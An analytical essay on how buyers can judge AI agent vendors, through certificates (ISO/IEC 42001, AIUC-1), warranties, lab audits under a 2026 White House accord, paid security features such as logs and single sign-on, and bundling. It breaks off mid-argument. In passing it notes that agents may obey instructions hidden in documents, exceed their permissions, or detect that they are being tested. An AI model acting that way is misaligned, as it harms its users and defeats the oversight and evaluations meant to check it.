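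ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To get the certificate, a company pays a certification body to check, for example, whether somebody is responsible for AI risks and whether the company assesses them and corrects problems. Certification bodies need accreditation, which gives buyers some protection against a certifier that passes everyone. But the certificate covers how the company manages AI and doesn't measure how any agent behaves. Two vendors could both follow their procedures faithfully and hold the same certificate, even if one sells an agent that leaks a file once in 10,000 tasks and the other would refuse to sell it.

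### Tests of the agent itself

AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety, reliability, privacy and accountability of AI agents, comes closer to what a buyer of agents wants to know. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) developed it with partners including the law firm Orrick and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The alliance now lists AIUC-1 certificates in a public registry, so buyers can check that a vendor has one. Certification involves technical tests of the agent, which auditors repeat every quarter. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the AICPA and AIUC have also begun offering AIUC-1 certification together with a SOC 2 examination, so that one package covers both the company and its agent.

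A careless vendor would find it harder to pass a test of its agent than to fill in a form. A certificate that depends on such tests could therefore meet Spence's condition, if enough careless vendors fail. The pass rate alone wouldn't show whether they do, because a high rate could mean either that the tests are easy or that only careful vendors apply.

Even quarterly test results can go out of date if the vendor changes the model between tests, and they are less informative if the model detects that it is being tested. An agent that passed with access to a few sample files might also do much more damage at an insurer that let it read everything.

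The organisations behind AIUC-1 are also closely connected. AIUC accredits the auditors itself, whereas separate accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC also sells insurance for agents. If it has to pay when a certified agent fails, it has a good reason to be strict, but if it earns money mainly from the number of certificates, it has a reason to be lenient. Desai runs Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited as an auditor. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) quotes Desai praising the testing that Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors, put its platform through. It also quotes an AIUC co-founder saying that the platform supports AIUC-1 audits. Fieldguide thus holds the certificate and supplies tools for awarding it. Its agents may be excellent, and a new field has few experts, but a buyer would have more confidence in a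 certifier with less to gain from the standard's success.

System cards, in which AI developers describe a model's abilities and report its safety test results, are another kind of evidence about behaviour. The developer pays for the tests, picks most of them and writes up the results. Even so, a careful reader can learn more, including unflattering facts, from a good card than from any certificate. Outsiders can also rerun some of the tests on a public model, so a developer that published invented numbers would risk exposure, especially if its model were worse.

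But a card usually covers only the model, not the agent built on it. Developers also choose different tests, or run similar ones under different conditions, so the insurer can't simply compare the scores on two cards.

### When the seller pays the certifier

In the 2000s, websites displayed seals from organisations such as TRUSTe to reassure visitors about privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether these seals identified trustworthy sites. It compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million of the most popular, using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested sites automatically. The software entered a fresh email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed programs from the sites on isolated virtual computers and checked for spyware.

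By this measure, 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less after seeing the seal. Edelman used Bayes' theorem to show that a certificate is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sellers are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In this sample, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones had TRUSTe's seal.

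TRUSTe's members still did significantly worse when Edelman compared only sites with features that could fail a test, such as forms and downloads. This addresses the objection that certified sites tended to be more complicated and so had more features to fail. The tests may also have measured the wrong thing, since TRUSTe's seal concerned privacy policies, and its rules allowed a site to send hundreds of emails a week as long as it followed its policy. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

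TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both claims could be true and the seal still uninformative, because buyers need to know which applicants failed. A certifier could turn away one in eight applicants and still attract a worse group than average, since dubious sites may gain much more from a seal than sites that visitors already trust.

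A competing seal from BBBOnLine did better, with only three untrustworthy sites out of 287, or about 1%, although with so few sites the difference from the average could be chance. Its top fee was $7,000 a year and TRUSTe's was $7,999, so price can't explain the contrast. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints, and examined them in detail, while TRUSTe relied mostly on sites' own assessments. But the stricter seal didn't attract much business. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the scheme to new ones.

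TRUSTe's revenue came from the companies it certified. In the short run, refusing or withdrawing a certificate cost it a fee, while a mistaken approval cost it little because its terms told users not to rely on the seal. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and said that none required a member to change anything. The share of untrustworthy sites on its membership lists rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, though Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behavior.

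A worthless seal can survive as long as people believe it, because companies will keep paying for it. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe survived because some users were slow to stop trusting its seal and others never stopped, so its respectable first members lent credibility to later ones. Corporate buyers are better informed than web users were in 2006, and an insurer's security team can read an audit report line by line, but these buyers have their own reason to keep asking for weak certificates. Grigg argued that a standard purchase protects the people who made it from blame. For example, a manager who collected a SOC 2 report before a break-in can show that the required paperwork was complete.

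The same conflict of interest exists whenever a vendor hires its own auditor. The auditor wants to be hired again next year, and the vendor can look for a more lenient one. Ross Anderson described how companies seeking official security certificates for computer systems shopped around for the evaluator who would give them "the easiest ride". Approving an unsafe product can damage an auditor's good reputation, and a professional body can discipline an accountant, but both deterrents depend on somebody discovering the mistake, which may take years with agents. Edelman proposed making certifiers liable for negligent approvals and publishing the complaints they receive. If the vendor agreed to give the auditor access, a group of large customers could also hire one jointly, so that the vendor would no longer control the fee.

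### Warranties

A warranty costs the vendor money only when the product fails, so it should cost a careless vendor more. In the earlier example, 2% of a careful vendor's customers and 6% of a careless vendor's had a serious incident each year. If a warranty pays W dollars a seat after an incident, it costs the careful vendor an average of 0.02W a seat each year and the careless one 0.06W. Ignoring what buyers would pay for the cover, the warranty separates the two vendors if 0.02W is at most $30 and 0.06W is more than $70. Any payout between about $1,170 and $1,500 a seat meets both conditions. Unlike an audit fee, the cost of a warranty grows with the number of customers.

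The result depends on the warranty covering most incidents. If the warranty pays $1,300 a seat, copying it would cost a careless vendor $78 a seat, too much to be worthwhile. If the contract excludes half of the incidents, the cost falls to $39 and copying becomes very profitable. Caps on the payout have a similar effect. For a customer with 50,000 seats, a $1 million cap comes to only $20 a seat, so the warranty would cost the careless vendor just $1.20 a seat.

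In *Cyber warranties*, Woods and Moore examined the terms of 15 warranties that came with security products. Two thirds promised only to repair or replace a defective product. Of the five that covered the consequences of an attack, one paid only for ransoms, while the others paid for costs such as hiring investigators and notifying customers. The limits ranged from $10,000 to $5 million. None of the 15 covered regulators' fines or claims by third parties, so a vendor could offer any of them and still pay nothing towards the harm its product did to outsiders.

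Some exclusions were reasonable and others were odd. A backup company would not pay if the attacker used weak or stolen passwords. A firm that reviewed source code paid only for attacks on known flaws, which was reasonable because it had never promised to find unknown ones. A monitoring company covered only "APT activity", meaning attacks by skilled, persistent groups such as government hackers, though simpler attacks are presumably easier to detect. Many contracts also required customers to maintain the product properly but didn't define proper maintenance. Terms varied so much that buyers could hardly compare warranties.

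Woods and Moore still saw a use for warranties, because the exclusions show what a product cannot do. They might be the most valuable part of an agent's warranty. If a vendor advertised its claims agent as secure but excluded losses from instructions hidden in documents, the insurer's lawyers would learn that the agent might not resist such instructions, which the sales team had not mentioned.

A later study, *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023), gives some evidence that better vendors are more willing to offer warranties. It compared about 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect laptops and other devices from attack. The five products with warranties averaged 4.81 stars out of five, and the others averaged 4.46. The gap is less solid than the number of ratings suggests, because only five products had a warranty and a few popular vendors could account for it. Customers also rate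 things like technical support and can't easily see how many attacks a product would miss, so the ratings don't show that warranties reveal security.

It is also unclear how much the vendors were risking. CrowdStrike's chief executive said in 2022 that the company had not paid any claims in the four years since it introduced its warranty. Coalition, an insurer that also employed Woods, takes this as proof that such warranties are largely marketing. But an excellent product would also produce no claims, and Coalition sells insurance against the same losses, so it has an interest in belittling the warranties. A buyer would need to know how many customers suffered a break-in and how many of those customers the terms excluded.

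Woods found warranties announced by 14 vendors since 2014, all of them security companies. Woods found none for other kinds of software, which is the larger problem for buyers of agents. A company that sells protection from attacks has a clear reason to promise that it works. A suite vendor sells mail, documents and now agents to customers who would mostly buy them anyway, so a warranty would bring it fewer new sales. It would also have trouble deciding what to cover, because an agent may cause harm through its model, its connections to other programs or the customer's settings.

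### The auditors promised to the White House

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to another kind of outside check when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or otherwise accessing systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

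An audit inside Anthropic or OpenAI could go deeper than anything a customer can commission. The auditor might see training records and failed tests, and could ask why nobody noticed an incident for months. An insurer should also worry about an agent gaining unintended access to other people's systems. The auditor will find little in the files, though, about risks the developer doesn't understand.

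The audits will also miss much of what the insurer is buying. Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow did not sign the accord. If the insurer uses Copilot, the accord may lead to an audit of controls at the company that trained the model, but not of Microsoft's work in connecting it to the insurer's files. Google is the exception among the big suite vendors, because it signed and makes both a leading model and an office suite. But even for Google, the accord concerns controls on frontier models, the most advanced ones, and does not cover how often an agent misreads a claim.

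According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each signatory has until 31 December to hire an auditor, form its internal team and announce a roadmap for technical controls. It has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and should aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing. The commitments are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce them.

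Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to risks it had already dealt with. A company could also replace an auditor whose findings it disliked, and its customers might never learn why.

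Buyers may not see the findings. Under the accord, the reports go to the board committee, and the published terms don't require that customers see them. A bank or insurer with a large contract might get a summary under a confidentiality agreement, as buyers commonly do with SOC 2 reports. A small firm would probably get a sentence on a website that would be true whatever the auditor found.

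## Security features sold as paid extras

Vendors offer audits and warranties as proof of a quality that buyers cannot see. They also sell security features that buyers can see, such as a log of who opened which file, and often leave them out of the basic plan. Many companies pay extra for these features. Buying them is less like buying a safer agent than it seems, so the same companies would not necessarily pay extra for a safer agent.

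### Why a vendor leaves out a cheap feature

Versioning is economists' term for selling several versions of a product at different prices. The better version usually costs more to make, but not always. In 1990 IBM introduced a cheaper laser printer that was 50% slower than its existing one. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), the two machines were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheaper one down. IBM wanted to reach customers who couldn't afford the fast printer without cutting the price for those who could. Deneckere and McAfee (1996) named products degraded in this way "damaged goods" in their paper *Damaged Goods*, and observed that the practice is fairly common.

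Software is even easier to damage than a printer, because the vendor only has to switch something off. Suppose a vendor sells cloud mail to a bank and a small clinic, one seat each for simplicity. Audit logs, which record who read or changed what, cost it almost nothing to provide. The most each customer would pay per month is:

| | Mail without logs | Mail with logs |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | $20 | $22 |
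| Bank | $25 | $50 |

If the vendor sells only mail with logs, it earns more by charging $50 and selling to the bank alone than by charging $22 and selling to both customers for a total of $44. If it adds a basic plan without logs at $20, the bank could buy that instead and come out $5 ahead. The plan with logs must therefore leave the bank at least $5 better off, which limits its price to $45. The vendor then sells one of each plan and earns $20 + $45 = $65.

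Nobody is worse off. The clinic gets mail it would otherwise have gone without, the bank saves $5, and the vendor earns $15 more. Deneckere and McAfee pointed out that damaging a product can have this result, which economists call a Pareto improvement.

The answer changes if the clinic values logs more. Suppose it would pay $30, rather than $22, for mail with logs. A vendor with a single plan would then charge $30 and sell to both customers, earning $60. It can earn $65 by selling the clinic a basic plan without logs for $20 and charging the bank $45 for the full plan. The clinic loses logs worth $10 to it but pays $10 less, while the bank pays $15 more for the same product. The vendor gains $5 and its customers lose $15. Versioning therefore helps buyers when a single price would shut out the small ones, and harms them when the vendor would otherwise sell everyone the full product at a price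 they could all afford.

Both calculations use the value the clinic itself places on logs. A clinic that has never noticed a break-in may undervalue them, and it has no particular reason to count what its patients would lose in one.

*Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) showed that selling a damaged version of a product is unprofitable if it keeps the same proportion of the full product's value for every customer. In the first example, if losing the logs halved the value of the mail for both customers, two plans would bring in $47, less than the $50 from selling to the bank alone. The vendor therefore needs to remove a feature that rich customers would miss much more than poor ones. Airlines did this by requiring travellers with cheap tickets to stay over a Saturday night, when people travelling for work want to be home. Security features also fit well, because a bank has auditors who ask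 for logs and staff who read them, while a clinic with ten employees probably has neither.

The vendor also needs some market power. If a rival sold equally good email for $30 and included logs for every customer, the bank would have no reason to pay $45.

### How paid logs exposed a break-in

In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft named Storm-0558 began reading mail in Microsoft's cloud. Investigators linked the group to the Chinese government. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a public-private panel that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government.

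When somebody signs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. The hackers had one of these keys, which Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire in March 2021. Because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's business mail also accepted tokens signed with this key, so the group could forge tokens to open almost any mailbox on the service. It broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

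Microsoft missed the break-in, but the State Department noticed it because it paid for G5, Microsoft's top licence for government customers (the equivalent for companies is E5). G5 included a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records when a person or program opens mail. Cheaper licences left it out. The department's security staff had used the log to list the applications that normally accessed its mailboxes, and had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that raised an alert when anything unusual did so. On 16 June they saw several alerts. The rule had produced false alarms before, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

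Buying the log would not have been enough. The Board heard that the log is so large that few organisations analysed it in detail, and that smaller ones would find it difficult to do so. Besides the licence, the State Department had three years' experience of odd behaviour in its mailboxes and staff with time to write rules.

The Commerce Department had no G5 licence and learned of the break-in from Microsoft a week later. Microsoft first told it that the hackers had taken data on 21 June, but logs it provided later showed them inside on 6 June. Microsoft switched on the premium logs for Commerce, but these covered only activity from then on, because Microsoft had not collected the earlier data for a customer without the licence. Commerce had to assess the damage from the parts of Microsoft's records that the company shared. The British victims didn't have the premium logs either, so Britain's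 National Cyber Security Centre couldn't verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

Other customers had trouble finding out whether they were victims too. Microsoft advised them to check their logs as far back as April 2021. But an analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023) pointed out that by then customers with the cheaper E3 licence could see logs only back to June 2023, and those with E5 only back to September 2022. Only about 12% of Microsoft 365's installed base had E5 in 2022, according to *Microsoft 365 E7*, a guide from NPI Financial, a consultancy that helps companies cut their software bills.

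The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and "should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had replaced its consumer keys by hand until an outage in 2021, after which it stopped replacing them, and it had no system to warn it that a key was too old. Other large cloud providers had controls that could have blocked or detected the forged passes. Microsoft left an inaccurate explanation of the theft uncorrected for six months, and when the Board finished its work, the company still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

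The Board said of selling detailed security logs as an extra, "This course of business should stop." It recommended that cloud providers log all access to customers' business data, including access by the providers themselves, keep the logs for at least six months, and charge nothing extra.

By then Microsoft had begun to change its policy. In July 2023, the month it disclosed the intrusion, Microsoft promised customers on its standard audit plan detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log at no extra cost (*Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*). It also promised to keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90.

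Delivery took longer. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (October 2023) quoted a security specialist who expected MailItemsAccessed to reach standard customers only in September 2024. *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit* (2024), by the Microsoft employee arishojaswi, listed 30 newly free logs. The first 11 arrived in November 2023 and covered Microsoft's video service and its workplace social network. The other 19, including MailItemsAccessed, reached customers worldwide as a preview in May 2024. They covered mail, Teams chats and meetings, and searches of shared files. Premium customers kept longer storage, faster export and some extra detail in the logs.

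It is hard to credit the market with this change. Microsoft said it had worked closely with customers and with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's cyber defence agency. CISA's director said the agency and Microsoft had been discussing the logs for over a year, so the talks began before the break-in, though the embarrassment probably sped them up. The US government is also a very large customer and, unlike the clinic, can summon Microsoft's executives to testify.

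### The surcharge on single sign-on

Single sign-on (SSO) lets employees reach all their programs through one login that their employer controls. The employer can then demand strong authentication everywhere and shut out a departing employee from every program at once. Many vendors include it only in their expensive plans, a practice that critics call the SSO tax. The website sso.tax lists offenders, including some that sell AI tools:

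| Vendor | Price without SSO | Price with SSO | Increase | Entry updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | $15.99 per user a month | $19.99 | 25% | 2023 |
| Slack | $7.25 per user a month | $12.50 | 72% | 2023 |
| HubSpot Marketing | $15 per user a month | $50 | 233% | 2025 |
| Hatz.ai | $90 a month | $450 | 400% | 2026 |
| GitHub | $4 per user a month | $21 | 425% | 2020 |
| n8n | $60 a month | $960 | 1,500% | 2025 |

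These figures overstate the price of SSO itself, because the more expensive plan usually includes other things and large customers negotiate discounts. Some entries are also years old. But customers who want only SSO still have to pay for the rest, which is the main complaint on the site. Its author would accept a surcharge of about 10% to cover the vendor's costs, but argues that vendors charge the listed increases to raise revenue.

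In *Site of Shame*, the lawyer Mitchell (2020) defended charging larger businesses for SSO and replied to the site that vendors understood SSO's importance well. On this reasoning, needing SSO is a sign that a customer has money. The security specialist Zeltser, in *Withholding Single Sign-On from SaaS Customers is Bad for Business and Security*, called it a weak signal. A small clinic with thousands of medical records may need SSO more than a big advertising agency does. Zeltser also warned that vendors who withhold SSO increase their own security risk as well as their customers'.

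Auditors don't stop vendors from charging extra for security features. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that SOC 2 and most similar frameworks don't cover the security features a vendor offers its customers. A vendor can therefore show a clean SOC 2 report to customers who can't afford its single sign-on.

Price is one of several obstacles to adopting SSO. CISA's *Barriers to SSO Adoption for SMB* (2024), based on discussions with vendors, consultants and small and medium-sized businesses, confirmed that vendors often offer SSO only in premium plans with a minimum number of users. Some businesses also found SSO hard to install, complained of vague or inaccurate instructions, or considered it an unnecessary expense. CISA asked vendors to separate SSO from premium packages and improve their instructions.

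### Security as standard equipment

CISA holds more broadly that customers should not have to buy security separately. In an October 2023 white paper, CISA and partner agencies from several countries wrote that security "should not be a luxury option" and compared it to the seatbelts in every new car. Their approach, called Secure by Design, requires manufacturers to take responsibility for whether customers get hacked and to ship products with the important protections switched on at no extra charge.

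The economic case for this is strong when a protection costs little to provide to more customers. A vendor can build a log once for all its customers, while thousands of clinics cannot each hire someone to make up for its absence. Versioning also has a benefit, as the first example shows, because a vendor forced to give everyone the full product might raise the basic price. But this argument for versioning is strongest for features that small customers hardly value. It is weaker for protections they would value if they understood the danger, and weaker still when outsiders suffer part of the harm.

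CISA had no power to impose any of this, so it asked companies to sign a pledge. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* states that SSO, logging and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) should cost nothing extra, but signatories promise only a good-faith effort over one year towards seven goals. Including SSO in the basic version is just one suggested way to meet the authentication goal, so a company could keep the pledge and go on charging for SSO. The pledge isn't legally binding, and CISA doesn't verify that anyone keeps it.

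Hundreds of companies signed. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* that Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who had led the campaign at CISA, had since founded their own software safety organisation. CISA itself again called in September for software makers to remove recurring weaknesses at the source rather than leave customers to defend against them, according to Zorz (2026) in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*.

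### Free upgrades that agencies later paid for

Another way to find out whether customers value security features is to give them away and then start charging. Microsoft did this with US government agencies. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, interviewed eight former employees who worked on the offer.

In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in late 2020, Russian hackers stole data from federal agencies, partly through a flaw in a Microsoft product. Many federal employees had Microsoft's G3 licence, which lacked security tools that might have alerted them to the attack. At a hearing in February 2021, a congressman asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether those tools were a profit centre. Smith replied that Microsoft was a for-profit company and that, apart from its philanthropy, "everything that we do is designed to generate a return".

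Microsoft soon offered agencies a free year of Advanced Audit, a tool for detecting and investigating attacks, but fewer of them used it than the company had hoped. At a White House meeting in August 2021, Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. Agencies could then get G5's security features free for up to a year, and Microsoft's consultants would install them. The administration had wanted the features included in existing licences, but an executive told ProPublica that giving them away permanently was a nonstarter. G5's retail price was nearly 60% higher than G3's.

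The former salespeople said every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, was paying for G5 after its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies also upgraded. The salespeople had expected this because removing the tools would have been expensive and disruptive. They also said they had advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' products that G5 made redundant. Two of those competitors, Trellix and Proofpoint, told ProPublica they had lost federal business. One of ProPublica's named sources now works for Trellix, so he has an interest in the story, though most of the other sources were anonymous former Microsoft staff.

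Microsoft replied that its "sole goal" had been to answer an urgent request from the administration. The company said agencies had no obligation to buy, were free to use other vendors, and kept the upgrades because the products worked well. It also said it had structured the offer to avoid antitrust concerns. Microsoft first claimed that the White House had reviewed the deal for such concerns, but withdrew the claim after Tim Wu, the adviser it had spoken to, denied approving anything. The Defense Department said it had tested several vendors' products and that the upgrade was crucial to its security.

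The renewals don't show who is right, because an agency that loved the tools would have renewed, but so might one that found them mediocre and dreaded removing them. The upgrade also included real protection, since the G5 licence let the State Department catch Storm-0558. The earlier free trial of Advanced Audit may be better evidence of demand. Take-up disappointed Microsoft until it sent people to do the installation. Agencies evidently wanted to avoid the setup work more than they wanted the security, which is a good argument for switching security features on by default.

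In 2025, the Trump administration announced deals that let agencies use ChatGPT for $1 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. ProPublica applied the same lesson to AI and warned agencies to be wary of such offers, because the price can rise once it is hard to switch products.

### Which controls on agents cost extra

Vendors of agents divide up their controls in much the same way. Microsoft's most basic control, which lets a global administrator switch off Claude in Copilot, doesn't require an extra product. It is a crude tool for an insurer that wants to stop one misbehaving claims agent and keep the others running.

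Some action logging is standard and some is premium. Since the change that followed Storm-0558, standard customers can see when an application opens a mailbox, which should also help them spot an agent reading mail it shouldn't. Microsoft keeps standard customers' logs for 180 days by default and premium customers' logs for longer. In its 2024 list, premium customers also got an extra field in most of the Teams logs, with information about the application involved. An insurer trying to determine whether an employee or an agent had read a confidential chat might need that field.

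Finer limits on what agents can access cost extra. Agent 365, Microsoft's control plane, gives each agent its own identity, access rules and a risk assessment. E5, previously the top licence, doesn't include these controls. Foley (2026) reported in *M365 E7 to Launch May 1 for $99 Per User Per Month* that customers would have to buy Agent 365 as a $15 add-on or as part of the new E7 suite. NPI Financial warned that several of its security and compliance features would still be in preview at launch, and advised cautious companies to check which ones were ready.

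The features that Foley and NPI Financial describe in the two products do not include approval steps, in which an agent asks a person before it pays a claim or sends a letter. Whether an agent asks first depends more on how its maker designed it and how the customer set it up than on the licence. Approval steps are therefore harder to compare between vendors than logs, but they may matter more to the insurer, because a log only shows a bad payment after it has gone out.

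Specialist vendors also charge extra for security features. n8n, whose tools companies use to build agents, charges 16 times as much for a plan with single sign-on (SSO) as for one without. SSO arguably matters more here than in an ordinary program. A former employee whose password still works may be able to change what the agents do in the company's other systems, which is more serious than being able to look at drawings in a design tool.

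### Paying for controls and paying for safe behaviour

CISA's white paper divides a manufacturer's security work into hardening (building the product so that attacks fail), features such as logs and single sign-on, and default settings. Price lists mostly cover features. The State Department paid for the best features Microsoft sold, and they worked, but attackers still stole 60,000 of its emails because Microsoft had protected a key poorly. Customers with cheap and expensive licences relied on the same key, and none of them could have paid Microsoft to protect it better.

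An agent's safe behaviour is closer to hardening. The insurer can check in an afternoon whether a plan includes logs, which its auditors may insist on, but it can't look up how often the claims agent will obey instructions hidden in a claimant's letter. Companies that pay for an agent's logs and access rules are therefore evidence that buyers will pay for protection they can see and that somebody asks them about. This doesn't show whether they would pay for an agent that needed less supervision, because nobody has offered them that choice in a form they could check.

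Selling the controls separately also gives vendors an awkward incentive, because demand for a control plane depends on customers thinking that agents are risky. If Microsoft's agents almost never exceeded their permissions, some customers might decide they could do without Agent 365. Microsoft is very unlikely to make its agents worse on purpose, since it would risk losing sales of Copilot, and Agent 365 also supervises other companies' agents. The more likely danger is that managers will have engineers work on controls that can be sold for a monthly price rather than on improvements in behaviour that customers would never notice. In its white paper, CISA uses the slogan "more secure products, not more security products" to call for the opposite priority.

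Small customers benefit in one way from safe behaviour being hard to see. A vendor can't charge a large bank extra for safety the bank can't recognise, so it gains little by removing that safety from a small clinic's plan. Both will probably get an agent with the same resistance to hidden instructions. This may not last for safeguards that cost money each time they run, such as a second model that checks every action. A vendor could sell that check as a premium feature, which the bank could recognise and pay for, while the clinic's agent would run without it.

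## How bundling changes the choice of an agent

When a log or a login feature has its own price, someone at the insurer has to decide whether it is worth the money. An agent often has no such separate review if it comes in a package with mail, spreadsheets and security tools, because the insurer may only decide whether to buy the package. Its savings from using another vendor's agent would then depend on how the first vendor has priced the rest of the package.

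### Four ways to sell products together

In pure bundling, a vendor sells two products only as a package. In mixed bundling, it also sells them separately, but the package costs less than its parts. In tying, customers can buy one product alone but must have it before they can buy the other. In free inclusion, the vendor adds a product to something customers already pay for, at no separate charge. Free inclusion is close to pure bundling, because the vendor can recover the cost by raising the price of the whole. When Microsoft announced higher suite prices for July 2026, it pointed to AI features such as Copilot Chat and to extra security and management tools (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft to increase Office suite prices across the board starting July 2026*).

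Microsoft's E7 suite, on sale since 1 May 2026, is a mixed bundle. It contains the E5 suite, Copilot, Agent 365 and the Entra Suite, which controls who can reach which systems. Microsoft also tied Copilot to its office suite until 1 December 2026, when it began selling Copilot to companies without Microsoft 365. Microsoft's *Expanding the availability of Copilot* (2026) says the standalone version has plug-ins for Google's files and calendars. This version lacks Work IQ, which lets Copilot draw on a customer's mail, meetings and chats.

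In June, Agent 365 still required another Microsoft product. According to SAMexpert's *Understanding Microsoft 365 E7 Licensing* (2026), a customer needed E5, Business Premium (a suite for smaller companies) or a security package for frontline workers. Agent 365's simplest functions, such as a list of the company's agents, came free with any Microsoft cloud subscription.

### Bundling without a rival

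A vendor can profit from bundling even if it has no competitors to hurt. William Adams and Janet Yellen (1976) explained how in *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly*. Suppose a vendor has negligible costs and two customers, who each want one seat and would pay at most:

| | Office suite | Agent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $70 | $20 | $90 |
| Advertising agency | $50 | $40 | $90 |

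If the vendor sells the products separately, it does best by charging $50 for the suite, which both customers buy, and either $20 or $40 for the agent. It then earns $140. If it sells only the package, it can charge both customers $90 and earn $180. The customers value each product differently but would pay the same amount for the two together, so one price can capture everything they would pay. If the bank valued both products more than the agency did, the package would earn no more than separate sales. Mixed bundling, which offers the package alongside the separate products, often earns more than selling only the package, because the vendor can also serve customers who want only one product.

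Yannis Bakos and Erik Brynjolfsson (1999) extended the idea to large packages in *Bundling Information Goods*. Suppose a vendor has 100 programs, and each customer values each program at a random amount between nothing and $10. If the vendor sells the programs separately, it earns the most by charging $5 for each. Half the customers buy each program, so the 100 programs earn an average of $250 per customer. In a package, the high and low valuations largely cancel out, and nearly everyone values the whole at close to $500. The vendor can charge $445, sell to about 97% of customers and earn an average of about $432 per customer.

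Bundling works best for products that cost almost nothing to copy. Agents use computing power on every task, which gives vendors a reason to charge separately for heavy use. Microsoft does this, and the price of its E7 bundle excludes much of the cost of building and running agents.

Bundling can even strengthen a vendor's reason to make its agent safe. Suppose one of the 100 programs is an agent that becomes less safe, so every customer values it $2 less. If the vendor sold the agent alone, the best price would fall to $4 and the vendor would lose 90 cents per potential customer. If it sold the agent in the package, it would have to cut the package price by $2 to keep the same customers, and would lose about $1.94 per potential customer. The bundling vendor loses more when a product gets worse because it collects nearly all the value of its products. But this is true only if customers notice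 the change and would refuse the whole package over it. If they can't see how safe the agent is, the vendor loses nothing, whether or not it bundles.

### Bundling against a rival

Critics of bundling usually worry instead that a vendor with a monopoly in office software will use it to take over the market for agents. Chicago school economists, including Aaron Director and Robert Bork, objected that a monopolist can collect its monopoly profit only once.

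Suppose every company would pay $60 for the suite, which costs the vendor nothing to supply, and $30 for an agent, which costs $20 to supply. Many firms make agents, so competition keeps the price at $20 and leaves the buyer $10 better off. The vendor earns $60 by selling the suite alone. If it sells the suite only with its own agent, a company that refuses the package can still buy an agent elsewhere and gain $10, so it will pay at most $80 for a package worth $90. After the $20 cost of the agent, the vendor still earns $60. If the other agents were safer and worth $40 at the same $20 price, a company that took the package would give up a gain of $20. It would then pay at most $70, and the vendor's profit would fall to $50. A monopolist should therefore let its customers use the best agent they can find.

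The objection assumes that all customers value the products the same way, that agent makers can survive however few sales they make, and that no agent will threaten the suite. Adams and Yellen had already analyzed bundling when customers value the products differently. Michael Whinston's *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990) considered a rival that needs a minimum number of sales to stay in business.

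Suppose only one other firm makes agents. Its agent is safer and worth $40 to customers, compared with $30 for the suite vendor's. Both cost $20 a seat to supply, and the rival must also recover $5 a seat in fixed costs such as testing.

1. While the vendor sells its products separately, it can cut the price of its agent to $20 at most. The rival can charge just under $30, which covers its costs. The vendor earns $60 from the suite.
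2. The vendor then commits itself to selling the suite only with its own agent. Every customer it loses to the rival now costs it a suite sale too, so it will cut the price of the package a long way to keep that customer.
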